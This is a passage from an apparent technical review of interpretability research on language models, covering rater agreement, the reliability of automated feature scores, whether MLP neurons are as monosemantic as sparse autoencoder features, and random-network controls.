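The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

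κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people judged whether the interpretations of 40 learned features were plausible. They agreed on 92.5% of the interpretations (κ = 0.83), which implies that they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. They agreed only 70% of the time (κ = 0.58) when classifying how a feature's inputs relate to its outputs.

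Specialists have agreed less on a harder task. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers examined features of Gemma 2 9B and sorted them into categories, such as features with a good description and features with no coherent pattern. Agreement between pairs of researchers, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. They differed mainly in how strict they were in choosing between those two categories.

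The three researchers classed between 45% and 51% of the model's 16,384 features as well explained, and blamed most of the failures on the features rather than the descriptions. This is much less favourable than a median of 12 out of 14. But each researcher gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier trained on those judgements labelled the rest. Against a reference set, the classifier's labels scored between 0.23 and 0.29 out of 1, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the hand labels, so the estimate of about half is very rough.

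A stricter or more lenient rater could easily get a median a few points away from Jermyn's. But that rater would presumably treat features and neurons alike, so the gap between 0 and 12 is unlikely to close. Bricken and colleagues also published all the features and neurons and suggested that readers sort them randomly and repeat the exercise.

Language models can provide as many extra ratings as needed, and they often agree with people. *C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini matched three human annotators on 97.3% of predictions about when features would fire, but agreement can be this high just because most examples are inactive and everyone predicts that. The scores from people and the model had a correlation of 0.74, which is good but leaves room for real disagreement about individual features. For *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), people and GPT-4o rated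 100 features, and most of their scores differed by less than two points.

Automated scores can still be too high. When Kim and colleagues replaced the human judgements with cut-offs on automated scores, the cut-offs put 58% of the features with no coherent pattern in the "well explained" category. One author decided the correct answers with help from a language model, so those answers are also a judgement. And if a language model writes a description and a similar model tests it, both may make the same mistakes.

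### Patterns that depend on the examples

People are good at finding patterns in short lists, even when the pattern is not what the unit responds to. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed this using BERT, an early language model from Google. They fed it four collections of sentences and looked at the ten that most strongly activated each unit. (They call these units neurons, but they are coordinates of the model's final hidden state.)

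Among questions from the website Quora, unit 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, its top examples were about historical events and mostly began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Any of these lists alone would have supported a confident description of the unit. On average, the annotators found 2.5 different patterns per unit across the four collections.

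Two annotators, who did not know how each list had been chosen, both found a pattern in 20 of 25 lists for single units and 27 of 33 for random directions, but only 4 of 29 lists of random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the furthest points in almost any direction tend to be a cluster of similar sentences. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the furthest cluster in a given direction differs between collections.

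Sampling from the whole range of activations, as Bricken and colleagues did, works well against the first problem because it includes weaker activations, where a pattern that holds only for the strongest ones will fail. The second problem requires varied text. The Pile is much more varied than a collection of questions or novels, but the ratings did not include a test on a separate collection.

Paulo and colleagues found that feature descriptions based only on examples with the strongest activations were concise and specific but missed many weaker activations. Descriptions based on examples from the whole range of activations scored higher on average but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

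Another risk is that the judge uses the same data to form an interpretation and to confirm it. Jermyn's rubric has this weakness because he based each interpretation on all the intervals and then rated how well those intervals fitted it. Claude's test avoids this by using new examples. Systems such as *SAGE* (2025) go further, using several language-model agents to propose an explanation, design tests for it and revise it.

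Reading a description before the examples can also bias a human judge. One of the three researchers in Kim and colleagues' study first read a feature's suggested description, "missing", then looked for that idea in the examples, found few matches and rejected the description. The researcher later noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The two who read the examples first did not have this problem.

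### Vague descriptions and missed cases

A description can pass a test without being very informative. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts* describes one English-language feature partly as "descriptive or explanatory statements, often focusing on actions, states, or relationships between entities", which would fit a large proportion of all prose.

Random text is a poor test for descriptions that are only slightly too broad. If a feature fires on chess openings, "text about games" will distinguish the passages that activate it from random ones almost perfectly, because few random passages are about games. Passages about poker would expose the mistake. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes similarly hard examples, where the feature is off but another feature with a similar direction is on. It also has two different language models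 write descriptions and test each other's, which reduces the risk of shared mistakes. Claude's original test had some protection from its 20 examples of top tokens in other contexts, but these can't expose a description whose topic is too broad.

Another approach is to have a language model write new text from the description, then check whether that text activates the feature. *FADE* (2025) calls this measure clarity and uses it alongside three others: how strongly the feature responds to the described concept, how exclusively it responds to that concept, and whether amplifying or removing the feature changes the model's output in the expected way. It found that methods relying on one measure often gave incomplete or misleading descriptions. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tries to prevent vague descriptions by using a structured language instead of free prose.

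Both original ratings also mostly fail to measure sensitivity, because most of their examples come from text where the feature fires. A feature for Arabic script that did not fire on half of all Arabic text could still score highly, because the judges would rarely see the text it missed.

Tian and colleagues looked for such gaps with the newly written passages described earlier. Their measure of sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the automated interpretability score, so a high score is weak evidence that a feature has no gaps. When they added descriptions to the instructions for writing the passages, fewer of the passages activated the feature, which they attributed to descriptions that were too general. Their results cover only about a fifth of the features they sampled, because they excluded rare features and those that stopped firing when they shortened the examples. The excluded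 features could well be less sensitive.

Some gaps are visible only when two features are compared. Kim and colleagues examined a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. The description of the "state" feature was accurate, and neither feature looked faulty when examined separately.

### Average scores and scores for single features

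A score also depends on arbitrary details of the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly, changing one detail at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. Reliability is 1 if each feature's score never changes, and around 0 if the differences between features are noise. Each cell below gives the figure for the small model Pythia-160M first, then the figure for the larger Apertus-8B.

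| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Reliability may be low across different collections of text partly because a feature really can be clearer in some kinds of text than in others. That doesn't explain low reliability when the examples are chosen at random from one collection. Low reliability can also mean that the features are all about equally interpretable, which leaves few stable differences to measure.

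The results for fuzzing are hard to reconcile with its correlation of 0.69 with human ratings. A measure's correlation with anything else generally can't exceed the square root of its reliability, and even a reliability of 0.35 would limit it to about 0.59. Fuzzing was probably more reliable in Paulo and colleagues' set-up, so its quality seems to depend on how researchers run it.

Average scores were much steadier. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. The comparison of features with neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity* relies on averages and medians, so this kind of noise affects it little. Comparisons between types of sparse autoencoder are less reliable, because the differences between three designs were small and changed direction from one measure to another. Rankings of individual features are the least reliable. When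 features were scored by simulation or detection, the ten best from one random choice of examples overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several random choices and reporting the reliability along with the scores.

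## Whether neurons are less monosemantic than learned features

In Jermyn's ratings, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 and the median feature interval scored 12. That gap depends as much on the neurons' low scores as on the features' high ones, but most later work examined only the features. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic published measurements of neurons in much larger models and reported that most of those neurons are interpretable. If they are right, learned features could be more monosemantic than neurons in the 2023 model but not in the models people use now.

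### Neurons with two signs

Most recent language models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of their input. One sum, the gate, passes through a smooth version of the ReLU, and the neuron multiplies the result by the other sum. Because the other sum can be positive or negative, the neuron can add a large positive or negative multiple of its fixed vector w to the residual stream.

Cammarata therefore counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. A pole is reasonable to compare with a learned feature or a neuron from the 2023 model, since neither can have a negative activation. But counting poles gives a higher monosemantic percentage than counting whole neurons would. If 90% of poles have one meaning, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one meaning at each pole, and even these can have two meanings in total.

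### Neurons that grow into related territory

From preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls these numbers a rough pointer and kept them in the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without them.

The percentages depend on how far down the activation range the auditor looks. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but it also responds, more weakly, to stories about other voyages and the steam engines of the period. When the auditor examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

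Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to its original target during training, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it polysemantic. Under superposition, by contrast, features that share a neuron can be unrelated, as long as they rarely interfere with each other.

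A patient observer can find a chain of associations between almost any two things, so a plausible story about a neuron in a trained model is weak evidence for this account. Tracking the neuron during training gives much better evidence, because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order.

His most direct evidence against superposition comes from image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He reports that 99–100% are easy to interpret in a version with later architectural improvements but the same model size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts.

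### Removing weak activations and predicting strong ones

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons of each layer into blocks called experts and uses a router to choose a few experts for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero on each forward pass, the loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would be a rise to about 2.06, and the probability of the correct next token would typically fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. So the model depends mostly on the strongest 7.8% of these activations.

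This result concerns only sparsity, and would hold even if each strong activation were a mixture of unrelated things. To find out what these activations do, Tigges and colleagues used the tracing method described earlier, and called each group of similar patterns a "mode". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

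Language-model agents also ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in several ways:

- Given a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's activation token by token. Tigges and colleagues removed the neuron, put the simulated values in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the strong-activation range it repaired 73% of the most that could be repaired.
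- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least informative of these because, as with learned features, testing against random text can hide false alarms and descriptions that are slightly too broad. The simulation result is more convincing because it weights errors by how much they affect the model's predictions. The written text shows that the description captures one way to make the neuron fire, but there could be others.

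### What a neuron contributes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These contexts are unrelated, but in both the neuron adds "John" to the output. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

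To read a neuron's fixed vector, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced in July. A Jacobian lists how much each number in an output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Averaging Jacobians over many token positions gives a linear map that turns a vector in the middle of the model into a list of words the model is poised to use. Shone and Dunlap also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

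They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons. A neuron that fires on two unrelated subjects doesn't count toward it if it contributes the same concept for both.

Part of this consistency is built in, because a neuron adds the same vector every time it fires, varying only in sign and strength. It can't add one thing to a text about software and something else to a text about religion. The same is true of a learned feature's direction. The result is informative because the fixed vector rarely blends unrelated concepts, as a cat-and-car neuron's vector would if it added "cat" and "car" together.

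The result also depends on how well the J-lens reads those vectors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. They built an improved version that mostly discards the positions with poor readouts. The lens is meant to find concepts a model could put into words, so it could miss a second contribution that only later neurons use.

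A neuron with a single output may still be unsuitable for some purposes. For example, someone who used the "John" neuron to monitor a model for password cracking would get false alarms from text about the Bible.

### How many neurons a token needs

The sparsity result from Goodfire came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron runs on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The study fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep, instead of fixing the number of neurons to remove.

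Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose steeply. The same happened in every dense family.

| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
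| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The claim that most neurons have a single function is consistent with 286,000 neurons contributing to a prediction. A larger model might keep track of more details about each token, with a neuron for each detail. But someone who understood every neuron would still be far from understanding a prediction, because so many neurons contribute to it.

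The share of neurons that a model needs is a more serious problem for the descriptions. If the largest Gemma 3 model has to keep 21.5% of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is kept on 21.5% of tokens. Tigges and colleagues could best describe a neuron's top 3% and bottom 3% of activations. In a dense model like this one, those descriptions would leave out most of the activations that the model needs. Learned features in the 2023 study typically fired on no more than one token in a thousand, so a short description had far less to cover.

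Routing in mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons' strong activations were unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens instead of the router, so much of their apparent selectivity comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

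The 92.2% figure also leaves out the shared expert, a block of neurons that runs on every token and that Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. With the shared expert included, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. If the strongest neurons are instead selected from all the active ones, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than when the shared expert is left out.

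### Which texts the neurons see

A different objection concerns the text used to judge neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory's value lies in predicting behaviour in new situations, and asks which prompts and documents produced the Goodfire results. The essay suggests trying nonsense, system prompts, strings known to provoke strange behaviour, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and text with random patterns that the model must learn from the prompt.

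This is a fair request, since units in BERT seemed to represent different things in different collections of sentences. A neuron could clearly represent one thing in ordinary web text and another in jailbreak attempts, which are rare in most collections but important to anyone using interpretability for safety. The text that agents wrote for Tigges and colleagues isn't limited to a fixed collection, but it is based on the neuron's existing description, so it is unlikely to reveal a meaning that the description missed. The objection applies equally to learned features, and a dictionary may also have no feature for something absent from its training text.

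### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if neurons are mostly monosemantic, models may still use superposition somewhere else. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical transformer working near full capacity compresses extra features into nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. She gives four reasons:

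1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference.
2. The residual stream needs compression much more.
3. Error correction to remove the noise is probably not worth what it costs.
4. VPD, a Goodfire method for breaking a model's parameters into components, finds fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

The second reason is the transformer's architecture. Each layer has its own neurons, but all the layers read from and write to the same residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, but its residual stream has only a few thousand dimensions. If most neurons contribute something different, their output vectors must overlap.

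The first reason is plausible but harder to assess, because it depends on how much noise a model can tolerate. In the three-feature example from the first section, interference did no harm as long as only one feature was on. The fourth reason depends on how reliable the decomposition method is, since a method that missed some components would also find fewer components than neurons.

Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026) still start from the opposite view. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes neurons as polysemantic, with each contributing to several features of the computation depending on context. They trained a one-layer transformer and decomposed it with dictionary learning before studying its weights. However, they agree with Linsefors about the residual stream. They expect even a perfect set of features to interfere there, because the features have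 to pass through a space with too few dimensions.

If Linsefors is right, the original argument for sparse autoencoders does not hold for MLP activations, which Bricken and colleagues studied, but still holds for the residual stream, the focus of much of the later work. Neurons would then be a ready-made alternative to learned features in the MLP layers. They might also help with the residual stream, since Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

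### How the median of 0 fits with the new figures

Several differences between the 2023 and 2026 studies could explain why one found almost no interpretable neurons and the others found so many.

Size is the most obvious explanation for the difference. The transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* had one layer of 512 neurons, and the largest Gemma 3 model has about 2,600 times as many. A model with so few neurons has to use each one for many contexts, and the cross-entropy argument from the first section gives a reason for those contexts to be unrelated. But Cammarata's account doesn't predict unrelated contexts. In his image models, limited capacity led to broader concepts, whereas the 2023 neuron responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, which have no obvious broader concept in common. Either small language models behave differently from small image models, or the four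 contexts share something that nobody has found yet.

The studies also differ in that the 2026 results mostly concern strong activations, while Jermyn's ratings covered the whole range. This can explain some low scores, but it less easily explains a median of 0. He sampled evenly by activation strength, so most of the intervals were well above zero. If a neuron responded to one thing at strong activations and to several at weak ones, he should have found at least a poorly fitting hypothesis, but a score of 0 means he had none.

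How easily an observer can interpret a neuron like the "John" one depends on whether they start from its inputs or its output. The interpretation "things that precede the name John" is easy to miss in a list of passages about software and scripture. The 2023 rubric required a single interpretation to cover both the inputs and the output.

Tools have improved too. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In an example he gives, the Titanic neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next, but the tool looked only at earlier text, so the neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things. Today's agents can also run experiments on a neuron, which a rater with a fixed set of examples can't do.

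Both sets of results can therefore be correct. Nobody has yet established how much each difference matters. The neurons of the 2023 model are public, so researchers could describe them with the 2026 tools. If most still had no clear function, the results would have to differ because of the model rather than the rater.

### Comparisons under one protocol

The headline figures for neurons don't compare them with learned features, and a neuron that is 90% clean could still be worse than a feature. Features have mostly scored better in studies that tested both the same way. The best-known example, besides the 2023 ratings and the fuzzing and detection tests of Paulo and colleagues, is *SAEBench*. It compared features from Google's public autoencoders for Gemma 2 with MLP neurons, the coordinates of the residual stream, and principal components, which are the directions in which activations vary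 most. The features had significantly higher automated interpretability scores than all three. Curt Tigges was a lead author of both this benchmark and the Goodfire study.

*SAEBench* uses a version of the detection test in which GPT-4o-mini judges 14 passages for each unit. Ten are random, two contain the unit's strongest activations, and two come from a sample weighted by activation strength. For a feature that rarely fires, a judge that always answered "no" would be right on 10 of the 14 passages, or about 71%.

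Gated neurons are at a disadvantage in this kind of test because they are almost never exactly zero. Such a neuron will nearly always activate somewhere in a random 128-token passage, so the result depends heavily on the threshold for counting an activation. A single description of both positive and negative activations also has to cover two functions. The describing model is given only a fixed set of examples, without the experiments that Tigges and colleagues used. Features do have an advantage under these conditions, but it could shrink if the test ignored weak activations and treated positive and negative activations separately.

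Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons and features by their causal effects rather than their descriptions, and found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. They used this to trace circuits, the groups of units that together cause a particular output, directly through neurons. This is compatible with the *SAEBench* result, since a unit can be one of the few that matter and still be hard to describe. But it removes one reason for preferring features, which was that explanations using neurons would need far too many of them.

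A fair test of monosemanticity would compare randomly chosen neurons and features from one MLP layer of a large model. It would count each pole as a separate unit and have the same agents describe every unit, with the same budget. It would then score the descriptions on unfamiliar text that includes near misses, at matched firing rates. Otherwise, a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 is compared with a neuron judged on its top 3% of tokens, which is 300 times as many.

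The test would also have to account for the reconstruction error that a sparse autoencoder always leaves, because anything polysemantic in that error would not appear in the features' scores. The neurons have no such error, since together they produce the layer's output exactly. A dictionary may also have many times more units than the layer has neurons, so it can use narrower descriptions, but somebody has to read many more of them. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to check the 90% estimate, which would improve the evidence about neurons, but the study would have to include learned features to test the comparison.

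## Comparison with random networks and random dictionaries

A high rating or automated score shows that a person or a language model can describe what a learned feature responds to, but not where the pattern came from. The feature might reflect regularities in the text itself rather than anything the network learned. One way to check is to repeat the measurement on a random network or a random dictionary. If the score is just as high, the original score can't be evidence of learning.

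Randomising the network tests whether the features depend on what the network learned in training. Randomising part of the autoencoder while leaving the network unchanged tests whether the autoencoder had to learn a particular dictionary to get its score.

### The transformer with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues ran their own random-network control by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in transformer A and training a new dictionary on the shuffled network's activations. Many of the dictionary's features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code, and the team could not make much sense of them. They concluded that training the transformer gives its activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

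The scores in their appendix are more mixed. On the next-token test, the shuffled transformer's features did no better than guessing, with a median accuracy of 50% against 74% for A/1. Human raters also scored A/1 higher. But on the main automated test, in which Claude predicts activations from a description, the shuffled transformer's features had the higher median score.

The two results in favour of the trained transformer follow partly from the shuffling itself. Shuffling scrambles the weights that lead to the output, so there is no reason to expect the tokens a feature favours to fit the text it fires on. The human rubric reserves 3 of its 14 points for next-token effects, and the shuffled features got none of them. That limits them to 11 points, and the median for A/1 was 12. A shuffled feature that fired only on "span" would therefore score below the median A/1 feature. These results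 are good evidence that the trained transformer uses its features, but they are little evidence that its activations are easier to interpret.

Single-token features explain the automated result. The team counted a feature as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from its top interval. The shuffled transformer had more of these features, and they responded only to their token even at their weakest activations, which makes them trivial to describe and predict. Among the remaining features, those in A/1 scored higher than those in the shuffled transformer, which scored about as badly as neurons.

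This can reverse the order of the medians. Suppose single-token features score 0.8 in both transformers, and other features score 0.5 in the trained one and 0.2 in the shuffled one. If single-token features make up 30% of the trained transformer's dictionary and 60% of the shuffled one's, the medians are 0.5 and 0.8. The shuffled transformer has the higher median even though neither type of feature scores higher in it than in the trained one.

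Trained transformers also have single-token features, especially when the dictionary is small. One example fires on every word that begins with the token "P". Bricken and colleagues think the transformer has many features for "P" in different contexts, which a small dictionary merges into one. Single-token features in a shuffled transformer have a simpler explanation, since every occurrence of a token starts out as the same vector. The automated score is high for these features in both kinds of transformer.

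A feature that fires only on "span" is monosemantic in the ordinary sense. So the random-network control shows that a dictionary can have many monosemantic features even when the network has learned nothing, but not that the automated score fails to measure monosemanticity.

### Random versions of larger models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran similar controls on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They say the 2023 automated scores effectively distinguished random from trained one-layer transformers. The next-token test did, and so did the activation test when single-token features were left out, but the overall median on the activation test was higher for the random network. Their results therefore differ less from the 2023 ones than they suggest.

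They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Token vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | random, with the trained mean and variance | random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | random, with the trained mean and variance | trained |
| Step 0 | the model's actual weights before training | random |
| Noise control | trained | a new random vector each time a token occurs |

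For each version, they trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at several layers, with 32 active features per token, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the feature descriptions and was the judge in the fuzzing test, which uses marked tokens. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

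In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. Random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. Heap and colleagues also trained autoencoders for two of the models on ten times as much data and got similar results.

The noise control shows that the test doesn't give everything a high score. Activations need some regularity to score well, but giving each token a fixed vector seems to be enough.

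This may also be why the gap narrows. The dictionaries have 64 features per dimension, which gives 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionary has room for a separate feature per token.

Some of the random networks' features show what the scores don't measure. One fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The token is the same but the three names are unrelated, so whether the feature is monosemantic depends on whether concepts are taken to be tokens or meanings. Llama described it as responding to nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. Even this poor description might do reasonably well at fuzzing, because "Stark" is at least a name, while many randomly marked tokens would be words like "of".

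Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained from random networks. Let p(t) be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, among the examples that activate it most. The token entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The entropy is 0 bits for a feature that fires only on "Stark" and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight different tokens. The average entropy rose from early to late layers in trained models, while in random models it was generally lower and did not rise this way.

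The noise control had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. Entropy and score are more informative together. In random networks, features that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions, but some such features in the trained network scored well.

The measure can also miss learned features. A feature for "the" in physics writing fires on a single token, so its entropy is zero, even though the network has to recognise the subject of the text.

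### Structure that a random network preserves

A random network doesn't destroy the structure of its input. Suppose each input vector is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D, with strengths z, so that x = Dz. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

Only the directions have changed, not the strengths, so the output can be described as sparsely as the input. A ReLU complicates this, but in a toy example with three features in two dimensions, Heap and colleagues found that the three-armed pattern of the data survived a random two-layer network and became slightly clearer. Random networks also made structureless Gaussian data easier to describe sparsely, so they may add some apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main results.

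An autoencoder that finds interpretable features in a random network may therefore be working correctly and detecting structure that comes from the text. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. They cite an earlier study of chess models, in which features from trained networks captured the state of the board considerably better than features from random ones.

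Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, two of the *SAEBench* researchers, responded publicly. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, they and others thought the results were valid but partly due to the scoring method.

*SAEBench* includes a comparison of its own, which Heap and colleagues' work inspired. It has two sets of TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 features, one trained on Pythia-1B and the other on the same model at step 0. On automated interpretability, using detection instead of fuzzing, the trained model was only slightly ahead. It was far ahead on two tests that use labelled data:

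- Sparse probing takes the feature that best separates texts with a given label, such as a profession, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has seen only male professors and female nurses. It removes features related to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart.

The random model scored higher on a third test, which removes the features for one label and checks that only that label's classifier gets worse. The benchmark's researchers caution against reading much into this, because the random model's classifiers were already less accurate. Classifiers with access to the whole residual stream were right 94% of the time for the trained model and 84% for the random one. The 84% means that much of what these tests measure is available from the words alone.

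### Recovering 3,200 known features

Training autoencoders on artificial data removes the need to interpret their features, because the correct features are known. In a February 2026 study, Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them to make each activation vector. They gave the autoencoders favorable settings, with a dictionary of 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8.

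They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always guesses the average vector.

| Frequency of the true features | Explained variance | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All equally common | about 0.67 (for the three designs on the right) | 99.9% | almost none |
| From very rare to common, as in real models | 0.71 | 43% | 7–9% |

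In the equal-frequency setting, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 true features. When frequencies varied, the autoencoder designs recovered almost only the most common features. This is direct evidence against the premise that an autoencoder with low reconstruction error and sparse activations will learn the underlying directions. A learned feature that matches no true feature also probably responds to a mixture of several, which would make it polysemantic.

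The percentages may not apply to real models, though, because the artificial data is very crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1. Suppose an encoder had the true directions and read each feature with a weighted sum, and 20 features were active at strength 1. By a normal approximation, interference would push about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features above a reading of 1, while only about 10 of the 20 active ones would read above 1. For 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, with 160 active, about 5 inactive features and 80 active ones would read above 1. Those are the dimensions of the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, so a real model could be much easier to decode than their artificial data.

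TopK recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common, so crowding can't be the whole explanation. The ranking also held on the more structured data of *SynthSAEBench*. With 100 active features per vector, the average cosine between a true feature and its best match was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other three designs, even though all four explained at least 84% of the variance.

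### Dictionaries that stay close to random

For the second half of the study, Korznikov and colleagues used real activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. Alongside ordinary autoencoders, they trained three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps the random directions it starts with, while its encoder learns normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
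- The frozen encoder keeps random weights for detecting features, and learns only thresholds and directions.

The abstract compares random baselines with fully trained autoencoders and gives 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But it uses the best baseline for each measure. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. These are the separate results for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma-2-2B:

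| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Causal editing replaces some of the feature strengths for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better. In the other two layers, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so we can learn very little from the near-equal scores there.

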